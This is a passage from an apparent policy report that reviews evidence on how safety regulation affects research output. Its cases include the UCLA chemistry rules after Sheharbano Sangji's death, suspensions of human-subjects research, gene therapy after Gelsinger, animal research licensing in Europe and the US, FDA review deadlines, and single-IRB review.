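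The NIH has also narrowed some research it still funds. In October 2026 it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers considered the restriction at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

### What a measurement would need

Nobody has yet measured the effect of the 2025 suspensions or the 2026 policy, and it is too early for published papers to show much. The number of suspended projects is known, but it doesn't measure lost research, because some of the scientists will have found other funding or moved to other questions.

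The research that the government is concerned about may be a small field. Gene Godbold and colleagues searched about 20,000 papers that use the phrase "gain of function" and found only 15 that described experiments meeting the federal criteria for the dangerous kind (*Most gain of function research is not dangerous*, 2026). The article's full title adds that most dangerous research isn't called gain of function, so 15 is far from a full count. Still, the harm from a ban this narrow would depend mostly on how broadly officials and universities interpret it.

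The suspended tuberculosis projects offer an unusual chance to study this question. If the Washington Post's account is right, reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of them safe before Memoli suspended them. Researchers could compare those laboratories with similar tuberculosis laboratories that kept their grants. With so few projects, though, the margin of error would be wide, and the NIH was cutting and delaying other grants during the same months, which could also affect the comparison.

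Stem cell research probably recovered more easily than research that makes viruses more dangerous will. American stem cell scientists turned to donors, states and foreign partners. Under the 2026 policy, universities that take federal money for the life sciences must look for similar risky work paid for by others and report it to the government every year. Federal money can no longer support research in countries of concern, and agencies must check the safety standards of laboratories in other foreign countries. Privately funded work remains legal for now, but the administration plans to explore ways to regulate it. Few donors are likely to be as willing to fund this work as they were to fund stem cell research that might cure diabetes.

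## Do stricter laboratory safety rules reduce output, and what do accidents cost?

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a highly flammable liquid when the plunger came out of her syringe. The liquid ignited and set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. UCLA then made its safety rules much stricter. Galasso and colleagues used the change to conduct the first large study of how such rules affect the number of papers chemists publish.

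Within 30 days, UCLA inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in its chemistry department. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and yearly inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. State investigators concluded that Sangji had not received the training California required, and found that the university's safety office knew staff in nearly every laboratory routinely worked without lab coats.

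In December 2011 prosecutors charged Sangji's supervisor, Patrick Harran, and the university's governing board with wilfully violating safety regulations. The board settled in July 2012 and agreed to stricter practices on every University of California campus, including written procedures for hundreds of chemicals. Harran, who could have gone to prison for up to four and a half years, reached a settlement in 2014 that included 800 hours of community service. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

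### The effect on publications

Galasso and colleagues followed 592 chemistry labs across the University of California from 2004 to 2017, excluding Harran's. They compared 512 wet labs with a control group of 80 dry labs. After 2008, wet labs published on average 0.28 fewer papers per lab each year than they would have if they had kept pace with the dry labs, a loss of about 3 percent from an expected 8.9 or so.

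That estimate has a standard error of 0.49 papers, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 papers a year (−14 percent) to a gain of 0.7 (+8 percent). The rules may have had no effect on output, or may have reduced it by as much as one paper in seven. If they had reduced wet labs' output by a tenth, a study this size would have failed to detect the effect at the 5 percent significance level slightly more than half the time.

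| Papers per lab per year | Wet lab average before 2008 | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campuses, all papers | 6.2 | −0.28 | −1.24 to +0.68 |
| All campuses, highly cited papers | 0.9 | 0.00 | −0.24 to +0.24 |
| UCLA only, all papers | 5.6 | 0.00 | −2.06 to +2.05 |

UCLA tightened its rules first, so a loss of output should be easiest to see there. The estimated effect on output at UCLA is almost exactly zero, but with so few laboratories it could be wrong by two papers a year in either direction.

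The main estimate may also understate the rules' effect, because Galasso and colleagues treated every campus as regulated from 2009, but UC Davis did not greatly increase its training and inspections until after the 2012 settlement. Wet labs' output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered. The dip could be due to chance, but it came when the rules were tightening across the system. Galasso and colleagues suggest that by the end of the dip, laboratories had developed routines, and safety officers had simplified the forms and made inspections more efficient.

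Wet labs might also have kept up their output because they received more money. Galasso and colleagues had no data on each laboratory's funding, but wet labs did not grow relative to dry ones, as they might have with extra money. Nationally, research funding rose faster after 2009 for computer science than for chemistry, which would tend to make the rules look more harmful than they were. At American universities outside the University of California system, the estimated effect was also close to zero, with a much narrower margin of error. But those universities did not all tighten their rules as UCLA did, so the result may only mean that their rules had changed little.

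### Does safety make research costlier or cheaper?

The study's economic model reduces the trade-off between safety and research to a single number between −1 and 1, written ρ (rho), which measures how much more costly or cheap one kind of effort makes the other. If r is a scientist's research effort and s the safety effort, the best choice of research effort is

r = 1 − ρ × s

In this model, ρ measures how much safety effort raises the cost of research. If ρ is positive, a stricter safety rule reduces research effort. With ρ at 0.2, for example, a rule that raises safety effort from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers research effort from 0.96 to 0.90. If ρ is negative, safety effort makes research less costly, and the same rule raises research effort. If ρ is zero, the rule leaves research effort unchanged.

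A small fall in papers could mean that ρ is close to zero or that safety effort hardly changed. Galasso and colleagues infer that ρ is small, because training and inspections grew so much that safety effort probably did change. They can't tell whether safety and research don't affect each other or whether safety helps research about as much as it hinders it, though they think the latter is more likely. The university also paid for protective equipment and built digital tools that made training and record-keeping quicker. A university that left its laboratories to cover these themselves might have lost more papers.

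If ρ is positive, the model implies that a uniform minimum safety standard would reduce research most in the least dangerous labs, because they were doing the least about safety beforehand and would have to add the most. Among 42 wet labs at UCLA, Galasso and colleagues found no significant difference in total output between the more and less hazardous ones, but the sample was small.

In a survey of about 2,400 scientists that Nature and UCLA published in 2013, one-fifth said that safety rules had hurt their productivity. Respondents most often named time and hassle as the barrier to better safety. These answers are compatible with an average loss of 3 percent that could be zero. If one-fifth of scientists lost 15 percent of their output and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 3 percent. Respondents may also have noticed the hours they spent on training but not the accidents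 it prevented. Thirty percent had witnessed a laboratory injury that needed medical attention.

### Fewer flammable and unfamiliar chemicals

To see whether the rules changed the direction of research, Galasso and colleagues checked which chemicals in papers from UCLA laboratories carried an international "danger" label. Wet labs as a whole did not reduce their use of dangerous chemicals relative to dry labs. But the eight labs that had used them most heavily before the accident reduced their use compared with the other 34 wet labs that were active throughout.

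Those eight labs published about 1.2 fewer papers a year involving dangerous chemicals, and most of the drop was in papers involving flammable ones. The chance that a lab tried a dangerous chemical no UCLA lab had used before in a given year also fell by 17 percentage points, about 40 percent of the average. Their use of unfamiliar safe chemicals did not change.

The overall subjects of the labs' abstracts changed little after the accident, but their papers that relied mostly on dangerous chemicals began to resemble their earlier work more closely. These labs seem to have kept their research programmes and taken fewer risks with the most hazardous experiments.

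With only eight labs, one or two could account for much of the drop. Labs selected for unusually heavy use of dangerous chemicals would also be likely to use them less later, even without new rules. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the drop was concentrated in flammable chemicals, the kind that killed Sangji, and faded after 2015. A return to normal would probably have affected other hazards too and lasted. The movement for greener chemistry is another possible cause, but the labs did not significantly reduce their use of chemicals that harm the environment.

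These data can't show what the labs would have discovered with the chemicals they avoided. The study also includes no count of injuries, so it doesn't show how much safer the labs became.

### What a laboratory disaster costs

Accidents also set research back, but most of the evidence on how much comes from case histories, which have no control group. The best exception is Baruffaldi and Gaessler's *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (2026). It covers about 100 fires, floods, break-ins and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, and matches each scientist whose laboratory was damaged with a similar scientist elsewhere, giving a sample of 488.

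The affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers on average and had not recovered 20 years later. Damage below $100,000 had almost no effect. Output fell lastingly when scientists lost things they had made themselves and could not buy again. In a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one scientist lost genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only standard equipment recovered within about two years. Scientists in older laboratories also tended to recover, often by changing their research direction.

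Baruffaldi and Gaessler excluded accidents that killed or injured people, so their figure doesn't cover cases like Sangji's. It also includes natural disasters and crimes that ordinary safety rules would not prevent. Even so, it allows a rough comparison with the cost of the rules. Suppose the rules cost every wet lab 3 percent of its papers, and a major loss costs a lab 16 percent for 25 years. For the rules to pay for themselves in papers at the University of California's 512 wet labs, the number of such losses they would have to prevent each year is

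512 × 3% ÷ (16% × 25) ≈ 4

That is a lot, given that Baruffaldi and Gaessler used only about 100 cases from two continents. If the rules really reduce output by 3 percent, the main case for them is that they protect people, but if they don't reduce it at all, any disaster they prevent also benefits research.

### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. Her lungs failed and she died on 2 June. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) sent inspectors in July and wrote that a routine literature search would have turned up the link between the chemical and lung damage (OHRP 2001). The first volunteer had been coughing and short of breath for eight days, but the researchers gave the chemical to others before the symptoms cleared and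 before they told the ethics board.

The inspectors also found that the university's boards had not discussed most new studies at a full meeting, which the rules required. On 19 July the office suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. According to PBS's *Research Halt*, the suspension covered 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants and about $300 million in federal money.

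Three days later, the office lifted the suspension for some studies. OHRP (2001) let low-risk studies resume at once if a board had properly approved them, and riskier ones if a full board meeting had reviewed them in the past year. The rest had to wait for a proper review, and the backlog was long because the boards had skipped that review for most protocols. Bor (2002), in *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'*, reported in April 2002 that the boards expected to catch up by summer, so some studies may have waited about a year. The university's medical school also doubled its boards from two to four, according to a later letter from OHRP (2002).

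Part of this delay came from work that Johns Hopkins should already have done, so it is hard to attribute all of it to the accident or the regulator. None of these accounts includes a count of the papers or treatments that were delayed.

Other universities had research suspended even though no one had died. Duke University's 1999 suspension followed an inspection that found incomplete records and board meetings without enough members. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reported that the university won permission to resume within four days. By 2001 federal officials had restricted or suspended research at nearly a dozen academic institutions, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). In one case, a father complained that a questionnaire sent to his child, a study participant, had asked about his family's medical history. The government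 stopped that study and more than a thousand others at the institution, according to Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say*.

Greg Koski, who took over the federal office in 2000, later wrote that the suspensions had created "a crisis of confidence and a climate of fear". In his view, institutions became so cautious that they held up research without protecting participants any better. If he is right, the suspensions, which lasted days or months, may have delayed far more research than they stopped directly. But the fear spread to institutions all over the country, so there is no good control group for measuring its effect.

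### Gene therapy after 1999

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited metabolic disorder, died on 17 September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The virus that carried the new gene into his liver had set off a massive inflammatory reaction. The FDA halted the trial in January 2000, and several other trials stopped. In 2002, two of ten children in a French trial developed an illness resembling leukaemia after a different kind of virus inserted the gene next to one linked to cancer. The FDA responded in January 2003 by halting American trials that used such viruses in blood stem cells, and eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

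Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports that these events almost extinguished the field. The number of trials fell less dramatically than that suggests. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) counts new trial approvals each year. The table's last column extends a straight line fitted to the paper's figures for 1993 to 1998.

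| Year | New trials approved worldwide | Expected from 1993–98 trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 113 | 80 |
| 2000 | 94 | 88 |
| 2001 | 96 | 95 |
| 2002 | 76 | 102 |
| 2003 | 53 | 109 |

Trial approvals fell by 17 percent in 2000, but from an exceptional peak in 1999. The totals for 2000 and 2001 were about what the earlier trend would have predicted. Gelsinger's death therefore had no visible effect on the number of trials for two years, although without it the field might have grown faster than the trend.

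The large shortfall came in 2002 and 2003. The leukaemia cases can explain much of the 2003 shortfall but little of the one in 2002, because the first child fell ill only in August of that year. Tighter oversight after Gelsinger's death may have taken time to reduce approvals, but researchers may also have been losing confidence for scientific reasons. Edelstein and colleagues note that critics had already pointed out that gene therapy had done patients little good. The 2003 count may also be too low, because the team compiled it only a month after the year ended.

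Gene therapy recovered slowly. *Gene therapies development* counts 120 trials in 2008, slightly above the 1999 peak, and 163 in 2015. Researchers had safer viruses to work with from about 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*, a history of Australian regulation. Safety problems probably delayed gene therapy by several years, but we can't tell from these counts how much of the delay came from regulators and how much from the need to invent a better method.

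### Safer scanners

Accidents can also create demand for research. In late 2009 American newspapers began to report that hospitals had given patients excessive doses of radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents and new products for radiation devices with those for other medical devices before and after the scandal. They found that companies developed more technologies to reduce radiation risk and released more new products.

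This happened even though the FDA's approval times for radiation devices had risen substantially compared with those for other devices (Galasso and Luo 2020, appendix).

The scanner makers responded differently from the chemists at UCLA, who avoided unfamiliar hazards after the accident. One likely reason is that a company can sell a safer scanner to worried hospitals, while a professor who finds a safer way to handle a chemical earns little from it. But companies do not always respond by inventing more. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell when suppliers to implant makers suddenly faced a greater risk of lawsuits.

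## Did animal research rules reduce research or move it?

Galasso and colleagues used theoretical chemists as a control group when they studied the California safety rules. Animal research has no obvious equivalent, because the rules cover nearly everyone at a university who experiments on vertebrates. Researchers have timed approvals, surveyed scientists and tested whether committees agree with one another, but none of the studies described here compares the output of regulated laboratories with that of similar unregulated ones. There is good evidence that the rules delay some animal research, but the evidence that they reduce it or push it abroad is mostly testimony.

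### A committee in each institution, or permission from the state

An American scientist who wants to test a painkiller on mice sends a protocol to the university's animal committee, and no government official has to approve the project. One committee may review work at several institutions. Several Harvard-affiliated hospitals and research centres have agreed to such an arrangement to avoid duplicate reviews, according to *Facilitating collaborative animal research*.

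*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) examined the committees at 21 of the institutions that receive the most NIH money. The committees had 23 members on average, and two-thirds of members were animal researchers. Hansen and colleagues argue that this biases committees towards approval. Two of the paper's three authors had ties to the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, but the membership lists came from the institutions' own filings.

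*Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which took effect in January 2013, requires scientists in the European Union to get authorisation for animal research from the state or a body it designates. It covers any procedure likely to hurt an animal at least as much as a needle through the skin. A project can go ahead only if evaluators judge that its expected benefit is greater than the expected harm to the animals. The authority has 40 working days to decide, or 55 for a complex project. The American rules set no such deadline.

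Each EU member state decides who evaluates proposed animal research. In 2022 Denmark had one evaluating body, Germany had 23, France 89 and Spain 93, according to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024).

Britain's system of project and personal licences dates from 1986 and also requires a licence for the place where the research is done. Davies (2021) explains in *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* that the EU directive closely followed parts of this system. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The government's Animals in Science Regulation Unit granted 472 new project licences in 2024 and approved 905 changes to existing ones. At the end of that year it had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors, or one for roughly every 170 of these decisions.

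### Missing the deadline

In 2017, 40 percent of European authorities' decisions took more than 40 working days. By 2022 the share had fallen to 25 percent, but some countries had become slower.

| Share of decisions that took more than 40 working days | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 43% | 92% |
| Portugal | 61% | 66% |
| Croatia | 18% | 65% |
| France | 66% | 58% |
| Italy | 73% | 49% |
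| Luxembourg | 100% | 25% |
| Germany | 79% | 21% |
| Lithuania | 100% | 10% |
| All reporting countries | 40% | 25% |

The European Commission listed only the countries where delay was a problem in one of the two years. The totals are not quite comparable because the 2017 figure includes Britain and the 2022 figure includes Norway instead. Some of the late decisions were legal, since complex projects may take up to 55 days.

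The official figures also leave out some of the waiting. The clock starts only when the authority has a complete and correct application, and some authorities pause it whenever they send the applicant a question. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017), which reviewed the directive's first years, quotes an applicant who complained that nobody looked at some projects for four to six months. In that review, 47 percent of the establishments that answered a question about the deadline said authorities missed it. The share was 74 percent in France and 32 percent elsewhere.

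Sugarman's team estimated the cost of ethics boards, but none of these studies does the same for animal committees. They mention only scattered costs. Several member states charge for applications, and one British fish laboratory employed someone just to enter records in a database.

Research institutions also impose some of the paperwork themselves. The *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* from COGR, an association of American research institutions, found that 47 percent of the 94 members that replied had stopped making scientists renew protocols when no federal rule requires it. The rest still required these renewals.

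### Would another committee have decided the same?

If two committees would decide differently about the same experiment, at least one is either stopping good work or letting bad work through. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether committees agree. Fifty American committees each sent in the last three protocols on animal behaviour they had reviewed, and each of the 150 protocols then went to a second committee, which could approve it as written, approve it with conditions, put off the decision or reject it.

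The reviewers' decisions were statistically unrelated to those of the original committees. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a note on the study in *Animal Welfare*, reports that agreement was no better than chance even for experiments that caused severe pain. Reviewers found 61 percent of the protocols hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, yet the original committees had approved 98 percent of them, as Hansen and colleagues report.

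Plous and Herzog acknowledged that second committees tended to be harsher, but found that this did not fully explain the disagreement. The result is also harder to interpret because the first committees were so lenient. If they approved about 147 of the 150 protocols, the second committees had only about three refusals to agree with, although they could also agree on the kind of approval. The second committees may also have known less about the protocols, because a protocol is easier to follow when its author can answer questions. A member of a British committee described a complicated application that made sense only after the scientist explained it at the meeting.

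Vague criteria seem to be part of the problem. According to Varga's *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013), the committees disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except expected pain, the only one with detailed definitions. The lawyer Rebecca Dresser found something similar in 1989, when 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. They mostly agreed that pain should be reduced, but agreed less on how to judge whether the experiment was justified.

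Approval rates this high suggest that American committees stop little research by refusing it. Swedish committees also approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, 18 percent of them after changes, mostly meant to make the experiments less unpleasant for the animals. Most of the burden on science must therefore come from writing, revising and waiting, or from experiments that researchers don't propose because they expect trouble.

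### The complaint, and the case for better experiments

ANIMPACT, an EU-funded project (2013–2016), interviewed 26 scientists in Britain, Denmark and Portugal, along with six people from drug companies and three from research funders. All of them thought animal research needed regulation, partly because a licence protects scientists from the public's suspicion. But ANIMPACT's *Final Publishable Summary Report* describes widespread concern about unproductive paperwork. One Danish scientist had waited a year for permission while competitors abroad published. The Commission did not list Denmark among the slow countries, so either this case was unusual or much of the wait fell outside the official count.

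Another Danish scientist pointed out that a licence can hold back animal welfare. If somebody discovers a better anaesthetic four years into a project, the team has to keep using the old one because the licence allows only that one. The directive requires a new authorisation only for changes that might harm the animals' welfare, but a few member states also ask for approval of improvements.

Other scientists in the same interviews thought the time was well spent, because filling in the application made them plan more carefully. They also had a scientific reason to treat animals well. One who tested attention in mice needed them calm and free of pain, because a stressed mouse would not concentrate on the task. But pressure to use fewer animals can leave a study too small to detect a real effect, which worried scientists, companies and funders.

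Of the 889 establishments that answered the European Commission's questionnaire, 40 percent agreed that the directive had improved the quality of science in their country and 18 percent disagreed. Many of those that disagreed said they had already been doing what it required. A third of the replies came from France, and the survey recorded opinions about quality rather than measuring it. The Commission concluded that it was far too early to tell and proposed no amendments, which the campaign group Understanding Animal Research reported with approval in *No changes to EU Directive proposed in European Commission review*.

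A more direct test is whether reviewers ask for the things that make an experiment reliable. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* checked 1,277 applications to the Swiss authorities for seven basic precautions against bias, such as assigning animals to treatments at random and hiding from the observer which treatment each animal got. Scientists seldom described them, and even the most common, naming the main outcome in advance, appeared in only about a fifth of applications. Some scientists may have taken precautions without writing them down, but the officials had no way of knowing. Review may well improve the care of animals, but the Swiss evidence gives little reason to think that it improves the design of experiments.

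### Fewer experiments, or experiments elsewhere?

Before the directive passed, scientists predicted serious damage. Roger Lemon, a neuroscientist at University College London who studied how monkeys control their hands, thought the 2008 draft would stop most basic research on primates "overnight" (Dolgin, *EU animal research under fire*). Parliament was then considering some 400 amendments. The final text restricted primate research without ending it, and member states later authorised further primate projects.

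Animal counts are a poor measure of whether research fell. Britain recorded about 2.64 million procedures in 2024, including the breeding of genetically altered animals, according to the British Society for Immunology. That was the lowest total since 2001, but the Royal Society of Biology warns that changes in funding and scientific priorities also affect the numbers. The 1986 act was in force throughout, so it can't easily explain why the total rose after 2001 and then fell. These laws also aim to reduce animal use, and a laboratory that gets the same result from 30 mice instead of 50 has done no less research.

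The number of authorised projects is a somewhat better guide. It stayed constant across the EU between 2018 and 2022, which is evidence against a continuing decline. But these figures would not show a sudden drop in 2013, and countries define a project so differently that one may cover a single procedure and another may cover five years of work.

Some work appears to have moved. Establishments told the Commission that they were sending studies to neighbouring countries, and a contract research company said its clients would not wait 40 days and might go outside the EU. One country refused a set of experiments on primates' brains as too severe, but another allowed them. Others reported that colleagues avoided animal experiments because of the paperwork. But nearly 70 percent of establishments agreed that high-quality animal research could continue under the directive, and only 5 percent disagreed.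 One organisation that described cancelled and transferred projects said it was hard to judge "the quality of research that did not take place".

Several European facilities closed or merged in these years. The European Commission could not tell whether bureaucracy had contributed, but thought the main causes were tight finances and the growing number of facilities in Asia. Cheaper laboratories would attract work from Europe even if the rules were identical everywhere.

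Primate research is the field people most often expect to move to China, and it is also the field where the effect of rules is hardest to separate from other causes. Nikos Logothetis, who ran a well-known brain research laboratory in Tübingen, Germany, announced in 2015 that he would give up monkey experiments after undercover filming by activists led to threats. In 2020 he announced plans to move to Shanghai. He blamed the activists and a lack of support, not the licensing system. China was the largest exporter of laboratory monkeys until it stopped exporting them in 2020, which made them scarcer and more expensive in the West. Scientists who moved to China after that may have done so because monkeys were easier to get there.

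Research can also move between species, or from people to animals. Scientists surveyed by ANIMPACT ranked scientific suitability first, ethics second and the directive third in choosing which animal to study, though only 76 of nearly 500 replied. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, an opinion article from the United States, argues that many scientists work on animals because an animal committee is much easier to satisfy than an ethics review board. The article infers this from how the two kinds of committee behave and does not count scientists who switched. If it is right, the stricter system for human studies has increased animal research.

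The directive changed some countries' rules more than others', which offers a way to measure the loss. Britain already had most of the system in place, while some countries had no formal evaluation of projects before 2013. Researchers could compare the number of animal studies published in the two groups of countries before and after that date, using work on human cells to allow for changes in each country's science as a whole. Germany's improvement after 2017 offers a second test. If slow approval was holding research back, German output should have gained on that of France, where most decisions in 2022 were still late. But the pandemic closed laboratories during that period, to different extents in the two countries.

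## Which features make a rule cheaper for researchers?

Governments often reform a safety rule by changing only one feature, which gives a rough test of how much that feature burdens researchers. Device reclassification provides evidence on whether rules should depend on risk, since patents rose sharply when device types left the strictest class. Other reforms kept the standard of evidence but changed how officials or committees reach their decisions. Good control groups are scarce for these reforms because a new procedure usually applies to everyone at once.

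### Deadlines for drug review

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time, within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing ones, and 12 months for the rest. If the agency missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for salaries. In 1997 Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months.

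Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 people the FDA added. How much money there was for staff seemed to matter much more than whether companies provided it. That rate can't hold over a wide range, because the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which would have cut 45 months from reviews that had averaged 27 months after the 1962 law. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the user fee laws were worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug producers.

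The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as a drug at the same stage before the deadlines. The ratio was about 2 in month four and about 1.5 in month eight. Approvals of other drugs bunched in month 12, and after 1997 in month 10.

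Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the agency had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected shares for 1993 to 2005, from which the number of drugs can be calculated.

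| | Drugs approved | Share with a severe safety problem | Number with a severe safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | 88 | 15% | about 13 |
| At other times | 226 | 5% | about 11 |

The original shares were 14 and 3 percent, so the corrections narrowed the gap. The result is based on about two dozen drugs. If five of the 13 near a deadline had been errors, the share would have dropped to about 9 percent.

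The 2012 paper adjusted for each drug's disease, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials near a deadline skimp on the last stage of a review, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

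*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, found several clear errors in the 2012 data and some obvious missing controls. After they corrected the errors and added the controls, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also co-written the FDA officials' objection in 2008, so they were defending their agency's record, but their point about the data is plausible because safety withdrawals are rare and reclassifying a few cases can change the result. Even a real association might have a cause other than rushed reviews. A reviewer with doubts about a drug will probably use all the time allowed, so doubtful drugs could cluster at the deadline even if nobody rushed.

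Other evidence suggests that regulators hurry even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months, although no formal target falls then. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but not the other way round. In American and European data, drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths in the American data.

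Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives that earlier approval saved, and they point out that rushed reviews might be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious, as Peltzman believed.

The 1992 law combined money for more reviewers with a deadline. The money looks like the safer part, because extra reviewers shorten the wait without pushing anyone to decide too early. A deadline alone may also achieve little. European authorities, for example, have often missed theirs for reviewing animal projects.

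### Publishing the criteria

Companies also lose months when they don't know what evidence a regulator wants. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern (not the Stern who described the insulin race) compared the first high-risk medical device in each new product category with the next one. The first devices spent 34 percent longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the next. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

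Stern found in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the novelty of a technology explained little of the delay in approval. The study covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, including those of familiar devices that officials had put in a new category. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983, for example, and from 1998 gave some modified models a new product code. Approval of these models was delayed too, although the agency had 15 years' experience of evaluating defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

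Formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the FDA would judge it helped. Stern looked at nine device types for which the agency published such guidance. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that later approvals came about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, faster. That implies a drop in approval time from roughly 15 months to 9.

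Nine device types is a small sample, and the FDA may write guidance only once it understands a device well, so reviews might have sped up anyway. The defibrillators suggest that experience alone isn't enough to speed up reviews. Stern's abstract reports no safety results. Guidance need not lower the standard of proof, so there is less reason to expect harm from it than from putting a device in a less strict class, though a checklist written for the first model could leave out a hazard in a later one.

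Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are least able to withstand the delay. Vague rules, such as the 2017 rule on killed pathogen samples, have slowed university scientists in a similar way.

### Notice instead of permission

In Australia, a drug trial can usually begin without the national regulator's approval. Under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, which dates from 1991, an ethics committee and the hospital or other institution hosting the trial must approve it, according to the government website Australian Clinical Trials. The sponsor only notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. Most Australian trials run this way, according to Cancer Trials Australia's *Australia as Your Clinical Trial Destination*.

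The scheme is fast by international standards. JETRO's *Guidebook for Clinical Trials in Australia* (2024), published by Japan's trade promotion agency, puts the minimum time to start a private site at three months once the documents are ready and the site chosen. MTPConnect's *Australia's Clinical Trials Sector* (2021), an industry report, lists speed as an advantage for phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. It also says companies regularly use Australian results in applications to the FDA and its European counterpart, so starting in Australia need not put them at a disadvantage later.

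It is harder to establish whether notification draws trials to Australia. A study by Hitchen, Shahnam, Manoharan and others, welcomed by Cancer Trials Australia (2024), used an international trial registry and found a rising number of phase 1 cancer trials in Australia. A growing share came from young biotechnology companies, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region. But the notification scheme was already decades old, so it doesn't easily explain recent growth. Other possible causes are an Australian research tax credit open to foreign sponsors, lower trial costs than in some other rich countries, and a growing number of Asian biotechnology companies looking for somewhere to test their drugs.

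When Europe's 2001 directive replaced notification with a requirement for permission in Germany, trial applications fell by only about 5 percent, although the earlier count was unreliable.

One reason may be that notification removes only one of several approvals. The ethics committee and the hospital still have to agree, and ethics review alone can take more than two months. MTPConnect's *Australia's Clinical Trials Sector* (2024) still listed faster trial start-up among four urgent priorities, which it described as hardly changed since 2021.

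It is also unclear whether notification is less safe. Under notification, an ethics committee has to judge a new drug's risks without the regulator's own assessment, but nobody seems to have compared injuries under the two systems.

### One board for many hospitals

Before 2018, an American study at 20 hospitals could need 20 ethics reviews. These duplicate reviews caused delays and contradicted one another, and some findings suggested they made studies less likely to meet ethical standards, according to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*. From 25 January 2018, the NIH required a single ethics board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. The Common Rule extended this requirement to most other federally funded research from 20 January 2020. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* gives that date and notes that little had been published about making the switch.

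The most encouraging figures come from INVESTED, an NIH-funded trial that compared two flu vaccines in people with heart disease and piloted the new model. According to the American think tank IFP, hospitals that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for those that didn't. But they also reported higher costs at the start and more administrative work, because the process was unfamiliar, and some still did parts of the review themselves.

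*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop with 63 invited participants from 47 organisations. Most hospitals that relied on an outside ethics board still made researchers submit the study internally. Some of these internal checks were brief, while others amounted to a full ethics review.

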